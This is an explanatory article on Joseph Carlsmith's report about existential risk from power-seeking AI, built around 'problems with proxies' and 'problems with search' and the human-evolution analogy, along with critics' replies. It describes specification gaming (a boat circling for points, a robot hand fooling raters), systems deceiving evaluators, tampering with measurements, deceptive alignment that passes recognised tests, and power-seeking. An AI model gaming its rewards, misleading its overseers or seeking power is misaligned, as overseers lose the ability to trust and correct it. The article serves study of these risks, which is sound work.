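# Carlsmith's "problems with proxies" and "problems with search", and the example of human evolution

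## The report and its first problem: optimising an imperfect measure

"Problems with proxies" and "problems with search" are two difficulties in controlling what an artificial intelligence (AI) system aims at. Problems with proxies arise when designers train a system on an imperfect stand-in for the behaviour they want. Problems with search arise when designers select systems by some standard, which may be perfect, but the selected systems aim at something else. The usual example is human evolution. Both names come from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether people could permanently lose control of the world to AI systems.

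Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on the "constitution" for its Claude models. The report came out of a team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's spending. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that the team wanted outsiders who did not trust the staff to be able to follow its reasoning and either accept it or point to the mistake. The report's form suits that aim because it breaks the worry into six premises and assigns a probability to each.

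### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what the system could do by gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans its moves in Go, but its model covers only the board, so it is not an APS system.

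In the table, each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the numbers as they accumulate.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
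| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (over $1 trillion in all) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and told readers to treat it as tentative. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note putting the total above 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises. By 2025 he was writing of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys the future of the human species, which is a broader claim with no 2070 deadline.

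The two problems support the third premise, which is that an unsafe APS system that people would be tempted to use would be much easier to build than a safe one, just as a plane that flies is easier to build than a plane that flies safely in all weathers. Building a safe system could still be possible. Carlsmith expects problems with proxies and problems with search to make a system's objectives harder to control, and he thinks bad objectives tend to lead to power-seeking, because power is useful for nearly any objective. There are exceptions. An AI that runs an electrical grid might, during certain storms, send electricity to only one of the two towns it serves. Its objectives would be at fault and the harm could be serious, but it would not be seeking power.

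Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because he thought it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would do a lot to prevent it, and because he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before release. With the other five premises held fixed, raising the third to 80% brings his overall estimate to about 10%, and cutting it to 20% brings it under 3%.

### Objectives, criteria and training

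An objective, as the term is used here, is what a system aims at when it chooses between actions. An evaluation criterion is the standard used to score the system's behaviour during training. The two are easy to confuse because people say that a program "is trained to win" as if training had given it the aim of winning.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Reinforcement learning is a common way of setting the weights. The network acts in an environment, and a scoring rule gives its behaviour a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. After many rounds, the network behaves in ways that score well. The designers choose the scoring rule and can observe the resulting behaviour, but they don't write an objective into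 the network.

When that behaviour is not what they intended, the objective may or may not be the cause. Carlsmith's example is an AI meant to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it was trying to do the right thing and failed. Carlsmith reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with the objective, and such behaviour can be competent. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

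### How a proxy comes apart from its target

A proxy is something that is correlated with what the designers want but can diverge from it. People often use proxies because what they care about is hard to measure. A government that wants a railway may pay the builders by the mile of track, since laying more track normally brings the railway closer to completion. But this also gives the builders a reason to lay track that nobody needs.

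The best-known case in AI comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that OpenAI's researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game awards no points for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race and used it as the reward. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored on average 20% more than human players.

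Suppose a race course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, and crossing the finish line earns a bonus of 100 points and ends the game. A good driver finishes in 120 seconds. In a lagoon beside the start, three targets reappear every 8 seconds, so a driver can circle there 15 times in the same 120 seconds, earning 30 points each time.

| Invented example: what the boat does in 120 seconds | Share of course covered | Points |
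|---|---|---|
| Drifts along the first stretch | 10% | 30 |
| Drives half the course | 50% | 150 |
| Finishes the race | 100% | 400 |
| Circles in the lagoon | 0% | 450 |

As long as training has produced only the first three kinds of driving, more points always mean more progress, so rewarding points trains the boat to head for the finish line. Once a few circling runs turn up, the same reward trains it not to head there, because training has reached behaviour for which more points no longer mean more progress.

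The designers could raise the finishing bonus to 200. Finishing would then be worth 500 points, more than circling in the lagoon. But if someone later runs the game with a limit of 200 seconds, 25 circles earn 750 points and circling is again the better strategy. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the boat as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. They note that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, that means the reward depends only on the change in the agent's position, so the agent loses by moving back whatever it gained by moving forward. A sounder repair to the invented race would give 10 points for every stretch of track gained and take away 10 for every stretch lost, so that a full circle earns nothing.

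So the boat problem is solved, and Carlsmith grants that similar problems are generally easy to fix while systems are weak and meet only a narrow range of situations. His argument depends on what happens as systems get stronger. Krakovna and colleagues explain that when a reward is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer algorithm may end up closer to what the designer intended. One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead.

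Designers cannot remove this inventiveness and keep the benefits. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol startled experts and proved pivotal, and it came from the same capacity for finding what people overlook. For Carlsmith, the main difficulty is that advanced AI is useful largely because it finds solutions humans would not think of, and a designer who cannot foresee a solution cannot easily check in advance whether the proxy will still match the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of such failures by 2020. The list shows that the failures come in many kinds, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they occur, because nobody was listing the rewards that worked.

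### When the measure is a person's judgement

Because rules are easy to get wrong, one remedy is to let people judge the behaviour directly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for doing this, developed jointly with DeepMind. A person watches two short video clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system uses many such choices to build a model of what the person wants, and reinforcement learning then trains it to score well on that model. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time. The backflip was more elegant than one the researchers got from a reward rule that took them two hours to write.

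Researchers also used the same method to train a robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be holding it. Human approval had been a good proxy for grasping until the hand learned a position that got approval without grasping anything. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which fixed the problem.

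That repair was possible because a person who looked properly could tell whether the hand held anything. Carlsmith is concerned about behaviour too sophisticated for the rater to understand. A rating then reflects how the behaviour looks, and a system can raise its ratings by hiding information or by influencing what the rater prefers. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical analysis of training on human feedback, uses the term "deceptive inflation" for one form of this, in which a system's performance looks better than it is. Carlsmith also mentions a simulated agent whose reward for picking up apples depended on where certain blocks stood. The agent learned to interfere with the measurement by tampering with the blocks.

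Carlsmith writes that human feedback may turn out to be enough. But it would have to work without unrealistic amounts of human supervision, cover behaviour whose consequences nobody has yet seen, remove the incentive to mislead the raters, and keep up as the systems improve.

The hand is better evidence for the third premise than the boat is, because the premise requires systems that are bad in some way but still look good enough to use. Nobody would deploy the boat, because anyone watching can see that it is on fire and going in circles. Carlsmith makes a similar point about household robots: if designers cannot give them the right objectives, we should expect the robots to be hard to sell, not a wave of them killing people's cats. The hand fits the premise better because it failed by looking good to the evaluator, although it was a weak system in a simulation and its trick did not last.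 Even so, looking good to raters is not the same as seeking power, and Carlsmith leaves open what kinds of power-seeking such behaviour would lead to.

### Knowing what people want

Optimising an imperfect measure can be a problem even for a system that understands terms like "helpfulness" or "what humans would want". The program steering the boat had no concept of a race, but a more capable system might recognise that nobody meant it to go in circles and still do so.

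Carlsmith agrees that such understanding would help, but he expects designers to get it anyway, because a system that grasps what people mean is more capable, whatever its goal. The hard part is making the system pursue what people want for its own sake. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a student copies a classmate's homework to get the marks. The student may know perfectly well that the teacher wants the class to learn the material, but has no wish to learn it. Understanding can even make matters worse, because a system that understands its evaluators well can deceive them more easily. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a model whose honesty in tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

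In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines training sophisticated agents to get bananas in an environment so complex that they must understand people to succeed. The agents might come to know what humans mean by "aligned behaviour" more accurately than humans do, and they would behave that way whenever it earned them bananas, but their objective could still be bananas. Humans could get good work out of them by giving them bananas, much as employers get good work out of people by paying them. This would work as long as the agents could not get the bananas some other way.

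## The second problem: selection and the example of human evolution

A training process that rewards agents for collecting bananas might produce agents that do not want bananas. Carlsmith allows in a footnote that they might instead want anything that led them to bananas during training. He calls this kind of failure "problems with search", and it can happen even when the designers have rewarded exactly the right thing.

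Carlsmith uses "search" to mean methods that try out many systems, or many versions of one system, and keep whatever does well on an evaluation criterion. Some programs do this by breeding generations of agents. Training a neural network does it too, since each adjustment of the weights replaces one version of the network with another that should score slightly better. The designers don't set the objective directly in either case, so training will keep a system even if it aims at something that merely accompanies high scores. A programmer who writes the objective in by hand avoids this problem but still has to write the right objective, so problems with proxies remain.

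### Selecting for agents that pass on their genes

Carlsmith introduces the human case cautiously, writing that "some think of human evolution as an example." Nobody designed evolution, so he imagines someone who wants to create agents that pass on their genes and who runs a similar process to get them. The process starts with a varied population, in which only the agents that leave offspring pass on their inherited tendencies. An agent that avoids injury is more likely to live long enough to breed, and a strong desire for sex or social standing can also lead to more offspring, so these tendencies spread over many generations.

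An agent can pass on its genes without caring about them or knowing that it has any. Wanting sex is enough, as long as sex leads to children. But birth control now lets people have sex without having children, and some people stay childless to further their careers. They pursue the same sorts of things as their ancestors, just as competently, but doing so no longer passes on their genes. The imagined designer would be disappointed, even though the scoring was not at fault.

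In this passage, Carlsmith mentions only passing on genes. Biologists have a more exact measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. Suppose a woman can either have one more child herself or put the same effort into helping her sister, who will then raise three children she could not otherwise have had. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so each of the sister's additional children counts half as much as a child of her own. Helping is worth 3 × ½ = 1.5, against 1 for having the child. A person with no children can therefore do well on this measure. Staying childless for a career is a better example of falling short on it than staying childless to help raise a sister's family.

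The term appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which Carlsmith credits as the main inspiration for this part of his report. The paper states that evolution selects organisms, to a first approximation, for inclusive genetic fitness, whereas people tend not to place explicit value on how common their genes are. Critics dispute whether the human case is a failure of selection, but the mechanism is easy to follow either way.

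### How it differs from a bad measure

Problems with proxies arise when the criterion doesn't match what the designers want, while problems with search arise when the system doesn't pursue the criterion.

| | The system pursues the criterion | The system pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion matches what the designers want | Intended result | Problems with search: human evolution, if the imagined designer wants agents that pass on their genes |
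| The criterion does not match what the designers want | Problems with proxies: the boat race, if the program aims at points | Both problems at once |

Both "ifs" matter. If a designer had wanted kind or long-lived creatures and counted descendants as a rough stand-in, the criterion would have been bad, and human evolution would move to the bottom row. The boat example counts as a problem with proxies simply because going in circles earned points that the designers should not have offered. The boat's behaviour does not show whether the program aimed at points in general, at hitting those three targets, or at nothing.

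The bottom right cell is not always the worst. If training in the invented boat race had stopped before any run circled in the lagoon, the program might have come to aim at the finish line. It would then have had the objective the designers wanted, even though it had not adopted their criterion. A designer could hardly count on that, but it shows that a mismatch between objective and criterion is harmful only when it leads away from what the designers wanted.

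The two problems are easy to confuse because Carlsmith uses the word "proxy" in discussing both. In problems with proxies, the proxy is something designers use to guide the system, such as points in place of winning or a rater's approval in place of a firm grasp. In problems with search, "proxy goals" are objectives inside the agent that nobody chose. In the evolution example, selection favored passing on genes itself, but people came to want sex, a proxy that went together with passing on genes among their ancestors.

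Hubinger and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction with different terms. Their "base objective" is the evaluation criterion, and their "mesa-objective" is what the trained system aims at. They use the Greek *mesa* to mean "below", as the opposite of *meta*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. In the table, outer alignment concerns the rows and inner alignment the columns.

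Hubinger and colleagues' account covers fewer systems than Carlsmith's. Inner alignment comes up only if the trained system is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches through actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They think most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything either and follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. Humans do search for ways to reach their goals, which lets them do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Carlsmith says he does not assume this set-up. He needs only systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, which APS systems do by definition.

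The paper also explains why the gap can stay hidden during training and matter later. Once training is over, a system's actions depend on its internal workings and no longer on the criterion. In familiar situations, the system still acts as the criterion requires. In a new situation, it may keep all its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal. But Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution only to explain this idea, and they warn in a footnote that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny." They call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can exist.

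### Two objectives with the same score

Carlsmith takes an example from Hubinger that shows the problem in AI training. Designers use gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, to train an AI system to reach the exit of a maze. In every training maze, a green arrow marks the exit, so the system could learn to look for either the exit or the arrow.

Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes and the system runs out of time in 20 of them. The designers then test it on 1,000 new mazes, only 100 of which have the arrow at the exit. Assume that it navigates equally well in both sets and stops when it reaches what it is looking for.

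| Invented example: what the system aims at | Exits reached in training | Exits reached in new mazes | Arrows reached in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit | 980 | 980 | 98 |
| The green arrow | 980 | 98 | 980 |

Both objectives get the same training scores, so the scores can't favour one over the other. Which one the system acquires depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn. In a version from the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, every door in training is red. A reward of 1 for reaching a door is then the same as a reward of 1 for reaching something red, until the system meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

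In the new mazes, the system that looks for the arrow navigates as well as it ever did, finding the arrow 980 times out of 1,000. In 882 of the mazes, it finds the arrow but not the exit. The criterion "reach the exit" would have penalised the system in each of these, but the training contained no such mazes, and even a perfect criterion can correct only behaviour that occurs while someone is applying it.

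This case is easy to fix by placing the arrow somewhere other than the exit in 50 of the 1,000 training mazes. The system that looks for the exit still succeeds 980 times, while the one that looks for the arrow drops to 931, so training can select between them. But the designers first have to suspect that a system might be looking for the arrow, and a real environment contains many things that might accompany success.

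### Agents that starved among the trees

The arrow-seeking system is hypothetical, but Carlsmith also cites a simulation that did produce unintended objectives, from Ackley and Littman (1992), *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. He had not looked into the experiment himself and relied on a description in Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. Shah (2020) quotes that description in full in a review of the book, also titled *The Alignment Problem*.

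The agents lived in a two-dimensional world where they could move, eat, reproduce and be eaten by predators. Each agent's genes contained a reward function, which determined how good or bad it found things such as food and nearby predators. The agent learned during its life to get more of this reward, and its offspring inherited the reward function with random mutations. The researchers started with random agents and ran the world for seven million time steps.

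Most successful agents ended up liking food and disliking predators, but there were odd gaps in their tastes. Some, for example, would approach food only if it lay to the north. When the researchers filled in such gaps, the agents became so good at eating that they ate themselves to death.

Trees offered a place to hide from predators, so agents that found trees rewarding tended to survive. As these agents aged, they became better at getting what they liked, until they never left the trees, ran out of food and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility".

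Selection, not a programmer, gave these agents a love of trees, which was safe only while they were not too good at acting on it. This supports Carlsmith's claim that a search can produce objectives that differ from its criterion. The example is weaker than birth control in one respect, because tree senility set in only after the agents had passed reproductive age. Starving at that point did not reduce their number of offspring, so selection never removed the trait, and large societies of tree-loving agents flourished. This result would have satisfied someone who wanted only agents that reproduce, but someone who also wanted them to live long would have chosen the wrong criterion, which is a problem with proxies.

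### Why training might settle on the wrong objective

How often search goes wrong in this way is, for Carlsmith, an open empirical question. He offers three reasons to take the possibility seriously.

An objective that merely correlates with the selection criterion may be simpler than the criterion itself, and therefore easier to learn. Humans, for example, did not have the concept of a gene until very recently. Evolving a mind with the explicit goal of "passing on my genes" seems much harder than evolving one that dislikes injury and wants sex, power and knowledge. Carlsmith adds that it might help to start with cognitively sophisticated agents, which may already have the right concept.

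Speed of feedback matters too. A burn hurts at once, but its effect on how many descendants a person leaves may take decades to appear. An agent that cares about the quick signal can learn from it long before the slow one arrives. Carlsmith's example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where leaving a level requires finding keys through a long series of correct steps. A beginner almost never completes the series, so a reward for leaving the level gives it almost nothing to learn from. The agent learns more easily if it is also rewarded for coming across sights it cannot predict well, which gives it something like curiosity. The game shows that a substitute goal can make learning easier, which is a reason training might favour one. But the designers of such an agent add the curiosity on purpose, so the game is not an example of training producing a substitute goal unprompted.

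The last reason concerns systems that understand their own situation. If doing well in training leads to release and more influence, a system with almost any objective has a reason to do well. Comparatively few objectives involve wanting to behave well for its own sake. Carlsmith therefore suggests that selecting for good behaviour may be more likely to produce systems that behave well as a means to something else. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a system pursues the selection criterion only as a means to another goal.

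This would be harder to fix than the green arrow problem. Moving the arrow exposes a system that looks for arrows, but a system that behaves well because it expects to gain from doing so may pass any test it recognises as a test. However, the greater number of bad objectives makes them more likely only if training picks among objectives roughly in proportion to their number. A preference for simple objectives, for example, could change the odds.

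Carlsmith also gives some reasons for optimism. The agents that perform best may be those that care about the criterion for its own sake, especially once they are sophisticated enough to understand it. If selection does not favour such agents, designers might learn to read a system's objectives from its internal states, or look for inputs that bring out bad objectives, as a tester might by moving the arrow. Still, much of modern machine learning searches for systems that do well on an external criterion and gives designers little direct control over those systems' objectives. On balance, Carlsmith thinks this makes safety harder to ensure.

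It also complicates one of the remedies Carlsmith considers, which is to give systems short-term objectives so that they have less reason to gather power that is useful only later. Designers who cannot choose a system's objective cannot simply make it short-term. Carlsmith thinks a short-term objective may be easier to produce and check for than most objectives, because being short-term is such a coarse property. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, is more doubtful. According to a summary of his view in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, giving a dangerous system a single short-term goal would require having already solved the hard part of the problem.

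### Soares, Carlsmith and the invention of condoms

In the same comments, Soares disagrees with Carlsmith about how much the human example proves. Soares gave a 90% probability to the third premise, that unsafe but attractive systems will be much easier to build than safe ones. Carlsmith gave it 40%. Soares said the thought that alignment might not be very hard sounded like a programmer's hope that the code would have no bugs. He called it blind optimism in the face of evidence such as humans, who were trained very hard for reproductive fitness and "still invent condoms".

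Soares expected alignment to be hard enough that nobody would finish it between the creation of the first sufficiently capable system and someone releasing one. He was not claiming that it is harder than anything people have ever done. To support his view, the condom example only has to show that intensive training does not by itself produce the right objective.

Carlsmith then sketched an optimist's reply that natural selection might have produced people who really aimed at fitness if something had watched for goals that drifted away from it and set up clever training environments in response. He answered "Maybe?", but objected that such work takes time and some mastery of a system's internals, especially if the result has to hold when the system moves from training into the real world.

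Carlsmith was replying to this sketch, not to the line about condoms, when he said that something like it was part of his own view. He did not see evolution as "especially strong evidence" about how hard it would be to avoid the problem, particularly its most frightening forms, for people who were actually and intelligently trying. He had already suggested in his report that if designers are actively trying, it might not be so hard to train systems not to seek power, and he added in brackets that evolution wasn't trying.

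The reply limits what the example can show but doesn't make it irrelevant. Human evolution is a case of selection with nobody checking what the agents had come to want. It corresponds to the 1,000 training runs in the maze in which the arrow always stood at the exit. The example is weak evidence of how well designers would do if they moved the arrow around, and it cannot show that they would think to move the right things.

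Much of the remaining disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about time. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years to work, with help from AI tools, on systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence about the real problem. He also doubted that releasing AI into the real world would be a single irreversible step, since developers could release systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and take back some of the systems' influence. Soares expected this period to be short, and thought that extending it much would take more worldwide coordination than was achievable.

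## Does the human case show a failure of selection?

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how much the invention of condoms proves, but both assumed that evolution had failed to make people want what it selected for. Several critics question that assumption, but they do not all dispute the same claim, because the example can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that agents need not want what selection favoured. A stronger claim is that they will depart from what selection favoured when they can. The strongest is that, when they do, agents who once scored well by the standard of selection will come to score almost nothing.

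Carlsmith only needs the human case to show that selection can produce agents that want something other than what they were selected for, and that these agents can act on those wants in new situations. The outcome doesn't have to be disastrous for reproduction, because his argument that bad objectives lead to power-seeking doesn't depend on how many children people have.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft of the report, accepts that people do not aim to spread their genes but denies that this is bad news. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that people still mostly pursue the things evolution selected them to pursue. Jacob Cannell, who writes online about AI, argues that humans are an enormous success in evolutionary terms, regardless of what they want.

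### Would a drive to spread genes have been better?

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave his objections in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies. He found the evolution analogy "only a little concerning". People deciding whether to move to another country do not ask how the move would affect the spread of their genes. Garfinkel thinks it would have been more worrying if evolution had inevitably given people a single-minded drive to spread their genes, because that would suggest that designers have very little room to shape what AI systems aim at. The closest parallel would be AI systems that, after enough training, always came to want to pass on their own weights.

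Carlsmith replied that he didn't think he had understood the point. He thought the example shows that selecting for a criterion does not necessarily produce a system that pursues it, and that a system that doesn't pursue the criterion will sometimes do badly by it even when it could do well. For instance, people could spread their genes by donating sperm, but they mostly don't. If people did try to spread their genes, he would infer that selection produces agents that pursue what they were selected for. That conclusion would reassure anyone who could find a good enough criterion, but the human case is evidence against it.

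The two draw different lessons from the same imaginary species, one bent on copying its genes. One explanation of such a species would be that selection instils whatever it selects for. That would be acceptable to designers, because they could choose what to select for. Another would be that any long selection process breeds a drive to copy oneself, in which case choosing a better criterion would not help. We could not use human evolution to decide between these explanations, because it selects for copying genes and both would predict the same result. We would have to look at a process that selects for something else, such as a breeder choosing tame animals, and see whether it also produced creatures bent on copying themselves.

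Real people fit neither explanation. Garfinkel is right that this counts against an alarming view, and it also counts against a comforting one, as Carlsmith says. Carlsmith's reading is the relevant one for problems with search, where the question is whether a good criterion is enough.

Sperm donation is also a better example than birth control. Parents who have fewer children may raise them better and end up with just as many descendants, so birth control doesn't necessarily reduce fitness. Sperm donation avoids this trade-off because other people bear and raise the children. A man with two children who fathered 200 more through clinics would have about a hundred times as many offspring for very little effort. Clinics could not take every man, and if all men donated equally, none would gain an advantage. Still, a man who aimed to spread his genes would look into donating, which most men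 who know about the option never do.

### Violence, control and what evolution rewarded

Garfinkel also argues that human ancestors often gained by violence. Based on the high-end estimates of violent death he recalls, the average person who passed on genes may have committed something like a quarter of a murder. He also cites David Geary's book *Origin of Mind*, which describes human evolution as mainly a struggle with other people for control of resources. Developers would virtually never reward an AI system for opportunistic murder, and they could regularly reward it for letting someone switch it off. A species with humans' evolutionary history would be aggressive whether or not Carlsmith's argument is right, so human power-seeking is poor evidence of what AI systems will do.

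Garfinkel finds the same history somewhat reassuring. Violence also brought retaliation and ostracism, and even this mixed feedback led many people to rule out certain acts, however useful. Consistent punishment should produce a stronger aversion. He finds it easy to imagine an AI system that foresees what it could gain by killing its user and rates the plan very poorly.

In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith was less trusting of such aversions. He suggested that people seldom consider murder partly because it seldom serves their aims, and that they would consider it much more often in violent, lawless surroundings where it did. In his reply to Garfinkel, though, he basically agreed that designers might manage to train in a dislike of bad kinds of power-seeking, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. He wrote that this depends on how well designers can specify what to penalise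 and on whether the dislike survives as the system becomes more capable. A system that has learned not to murder people might put them into cryonic storage instead. Designers also can't penalise everything that resembles gaining power, because they will probably want the system to keep itself running and to learn useful things.

This exchange has little bearing on problems with search. Carlsmith writes in his report that his argument is not "humans seek power, therefore AIs will too". Garfinkel's point is about which objectives a selection process is likely to produce, and some of those may be welcome. For example, a person who refuses to kill a rival, even though they could do it undetected and would have more descendants as a result, has also departed from what selection favours.

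### What was evolution selecting for?

Sotala disputes an earlier step in the example. In his view, the target of selection is the trait, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours it. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose one gene sets the colour, with a pale version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies, some of which look pale enough for other reasons. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

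| Moth's two copies | Moths | Allowed to breed | Pale copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pale | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Both dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The population started with 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The average number of copies each one left, which is its fitness, was therefore 45 for pale and 32.5 for dark. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and whichever colour the breeder preferred would have had the higher fitness.

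The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark moths spread in English cities when soot blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Sotala argues that if evolution has no single target, we have reason to expect minds that aim at what it did select for, such as looking after one's children, but not minds that aim at fitness. Most people do care about looking after their children.

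One commenter answered that nobody chooses the colour in advance in the wild. Dark moths spread because birds overlooked them, so survival and reproduction determined which colour selection favoured. The commenter added that reinforcement learning also lacks a fixed target in Sotala's sense, especially when agents train against each other. Early in training, AlphaGo might earn reward with a tactic that beats weak opponents, then stop earning it once they learn the defence.

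Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can reverse itself. For example, some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote. Once they have killed every rival that lacks the antidote, making the toxin only wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop. The commenter was not persuaded, because whether a position is winning depends on the opponent, much as survival depends on the hazards in the environment. If winning counts as AlphaGo's fixed target even though its tactics change, then leaving copies of their genes can count as the bacteria's fixed target in the same way.

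Carlsmith can avoid most of this dispute, because his imagined designer has a fixed criterion even if evolution does not.

### Small families before modern contraception

Sotala also rejects the idea that the desire for sex was enough to produce children until contraception was available. A baby dies unless someone looks after it, so people must also have wanted children, or wanted to care for them. People also limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry and feed children for years, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work.

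Sotala concludes that evolution gave people several desires and a way of weighting them to suit their circumstances. Modern people who have few children still weigh their desires in this way. In a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of those polled had children or wanted them.

Another commenter objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because it comes after a pregnancy that is a great burden on the mother and may kill her. The commenter also asked why so few men donate to sperm banks, when some have fathered hundreds of children that way. Sotala answered that sperm banks did not exist when humans evolved, so evolution never selected for using them. This explains why most men don't use them, but it doesn't show that their objectives still match fitness. On Carlsmith's account, objectives and fitness can diverge in new circumstances, and sperm banks are one such circumstance.

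Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its effects have changed, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may not pursue it in another. He objects to the bolder argument that people have abandoned what evolution selected for, so AI systems can be expected to stray so far from their training that their behaviour becomes almost unrecognisable. Carlsmith's passage on problems with search needs only the first argument.

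### Counting humans

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell measures evolution's success roughly by the number of copies of human genes, rather than by what people want. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. He compares people who cite condoms as a failure to an engineer who criticises one detail of a design and overlooks how well the whole thing performs. In his view, evolution had several ways to keep people reproducing, and it hardly matters that each of them fails in many individuals. A real failure would have been a species that became intelligent, lost interest in breeding and died out, but nobody has found traces of an earlier civilisation to suggest that this has happened.

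The absence of ruins is weak evidence. As one commenter noted, if intelligent species are rare, there would be few ruins regardless of how such species usually fare. Cannell himself grants that if humans had failed in this way, nobody would be here to ask the question.

A more basic reply is that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population rather than large populations, and a gene can increase its share while the population shrinks. In an invented species that reproduces without mating, each animal leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average when none carries a certain gene. Carriers foul the water for everyone, so as the gene spreads, the figure for non-carriers falls steadily towards 0.8. Carriers always leave 0.1 more than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. Each animal then leaves 0.9 offspring on average, and 1,000 animals dwindle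 to about 120 in twenty generations.

One commenter objected that, by this standard, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a complete success if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell answered that selection also works between groups and species, which holds such genes back. The commenter replied that the vast majority of selection happens between genes in the same population, and added that anyone can make a search look successful by taking its most extreme result and declaring that it was the target all along.

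The commenters also disagreed about falling birth rates. One put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, still above the 2.1 that keeps a population steady, and expected groups with more children to replace those with fewer. Another replied that culture now changes family size faster than selection can correct it.

Another commenter separated claims that people often conflate. A learning system rewarded for some result need not explicitly want that result, but this does not mean that it cannot. How likely it is to fail catastrophically at producing the result depends on how it learns. If it wants something merely close to the result, it may or may not keep producing plenty of the result once it can reshape itself and the world. The commenter granted that humans today clearly do better than the "very low bar" of failing at fitness altogether. Cannell went further, arguing that an ancient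 Sumerian who lived for the success of children and kin did explicitly want fitness, although the term "inclusive genetic fitness" dates only from 1964.

Cannell also sets a low bar for success. He counts anything well short of extinction, so a future with only a few million humans would still be a partial success. In the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, someone asked whether he would call it a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a random person cares about having as many descendants as possible. This case is difficult for an argument from numbers because in a large population, people who have many children make up for those who have none, but a single AI has no others to make up for it.

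Cannell does show that humans are not an example of ruin, at least so far. Carlsmith's imagined designer would be pleased with eight billion people if they wanted a species that spreads, but not if they wanted agents that pass on their genes whenever they get the chance.

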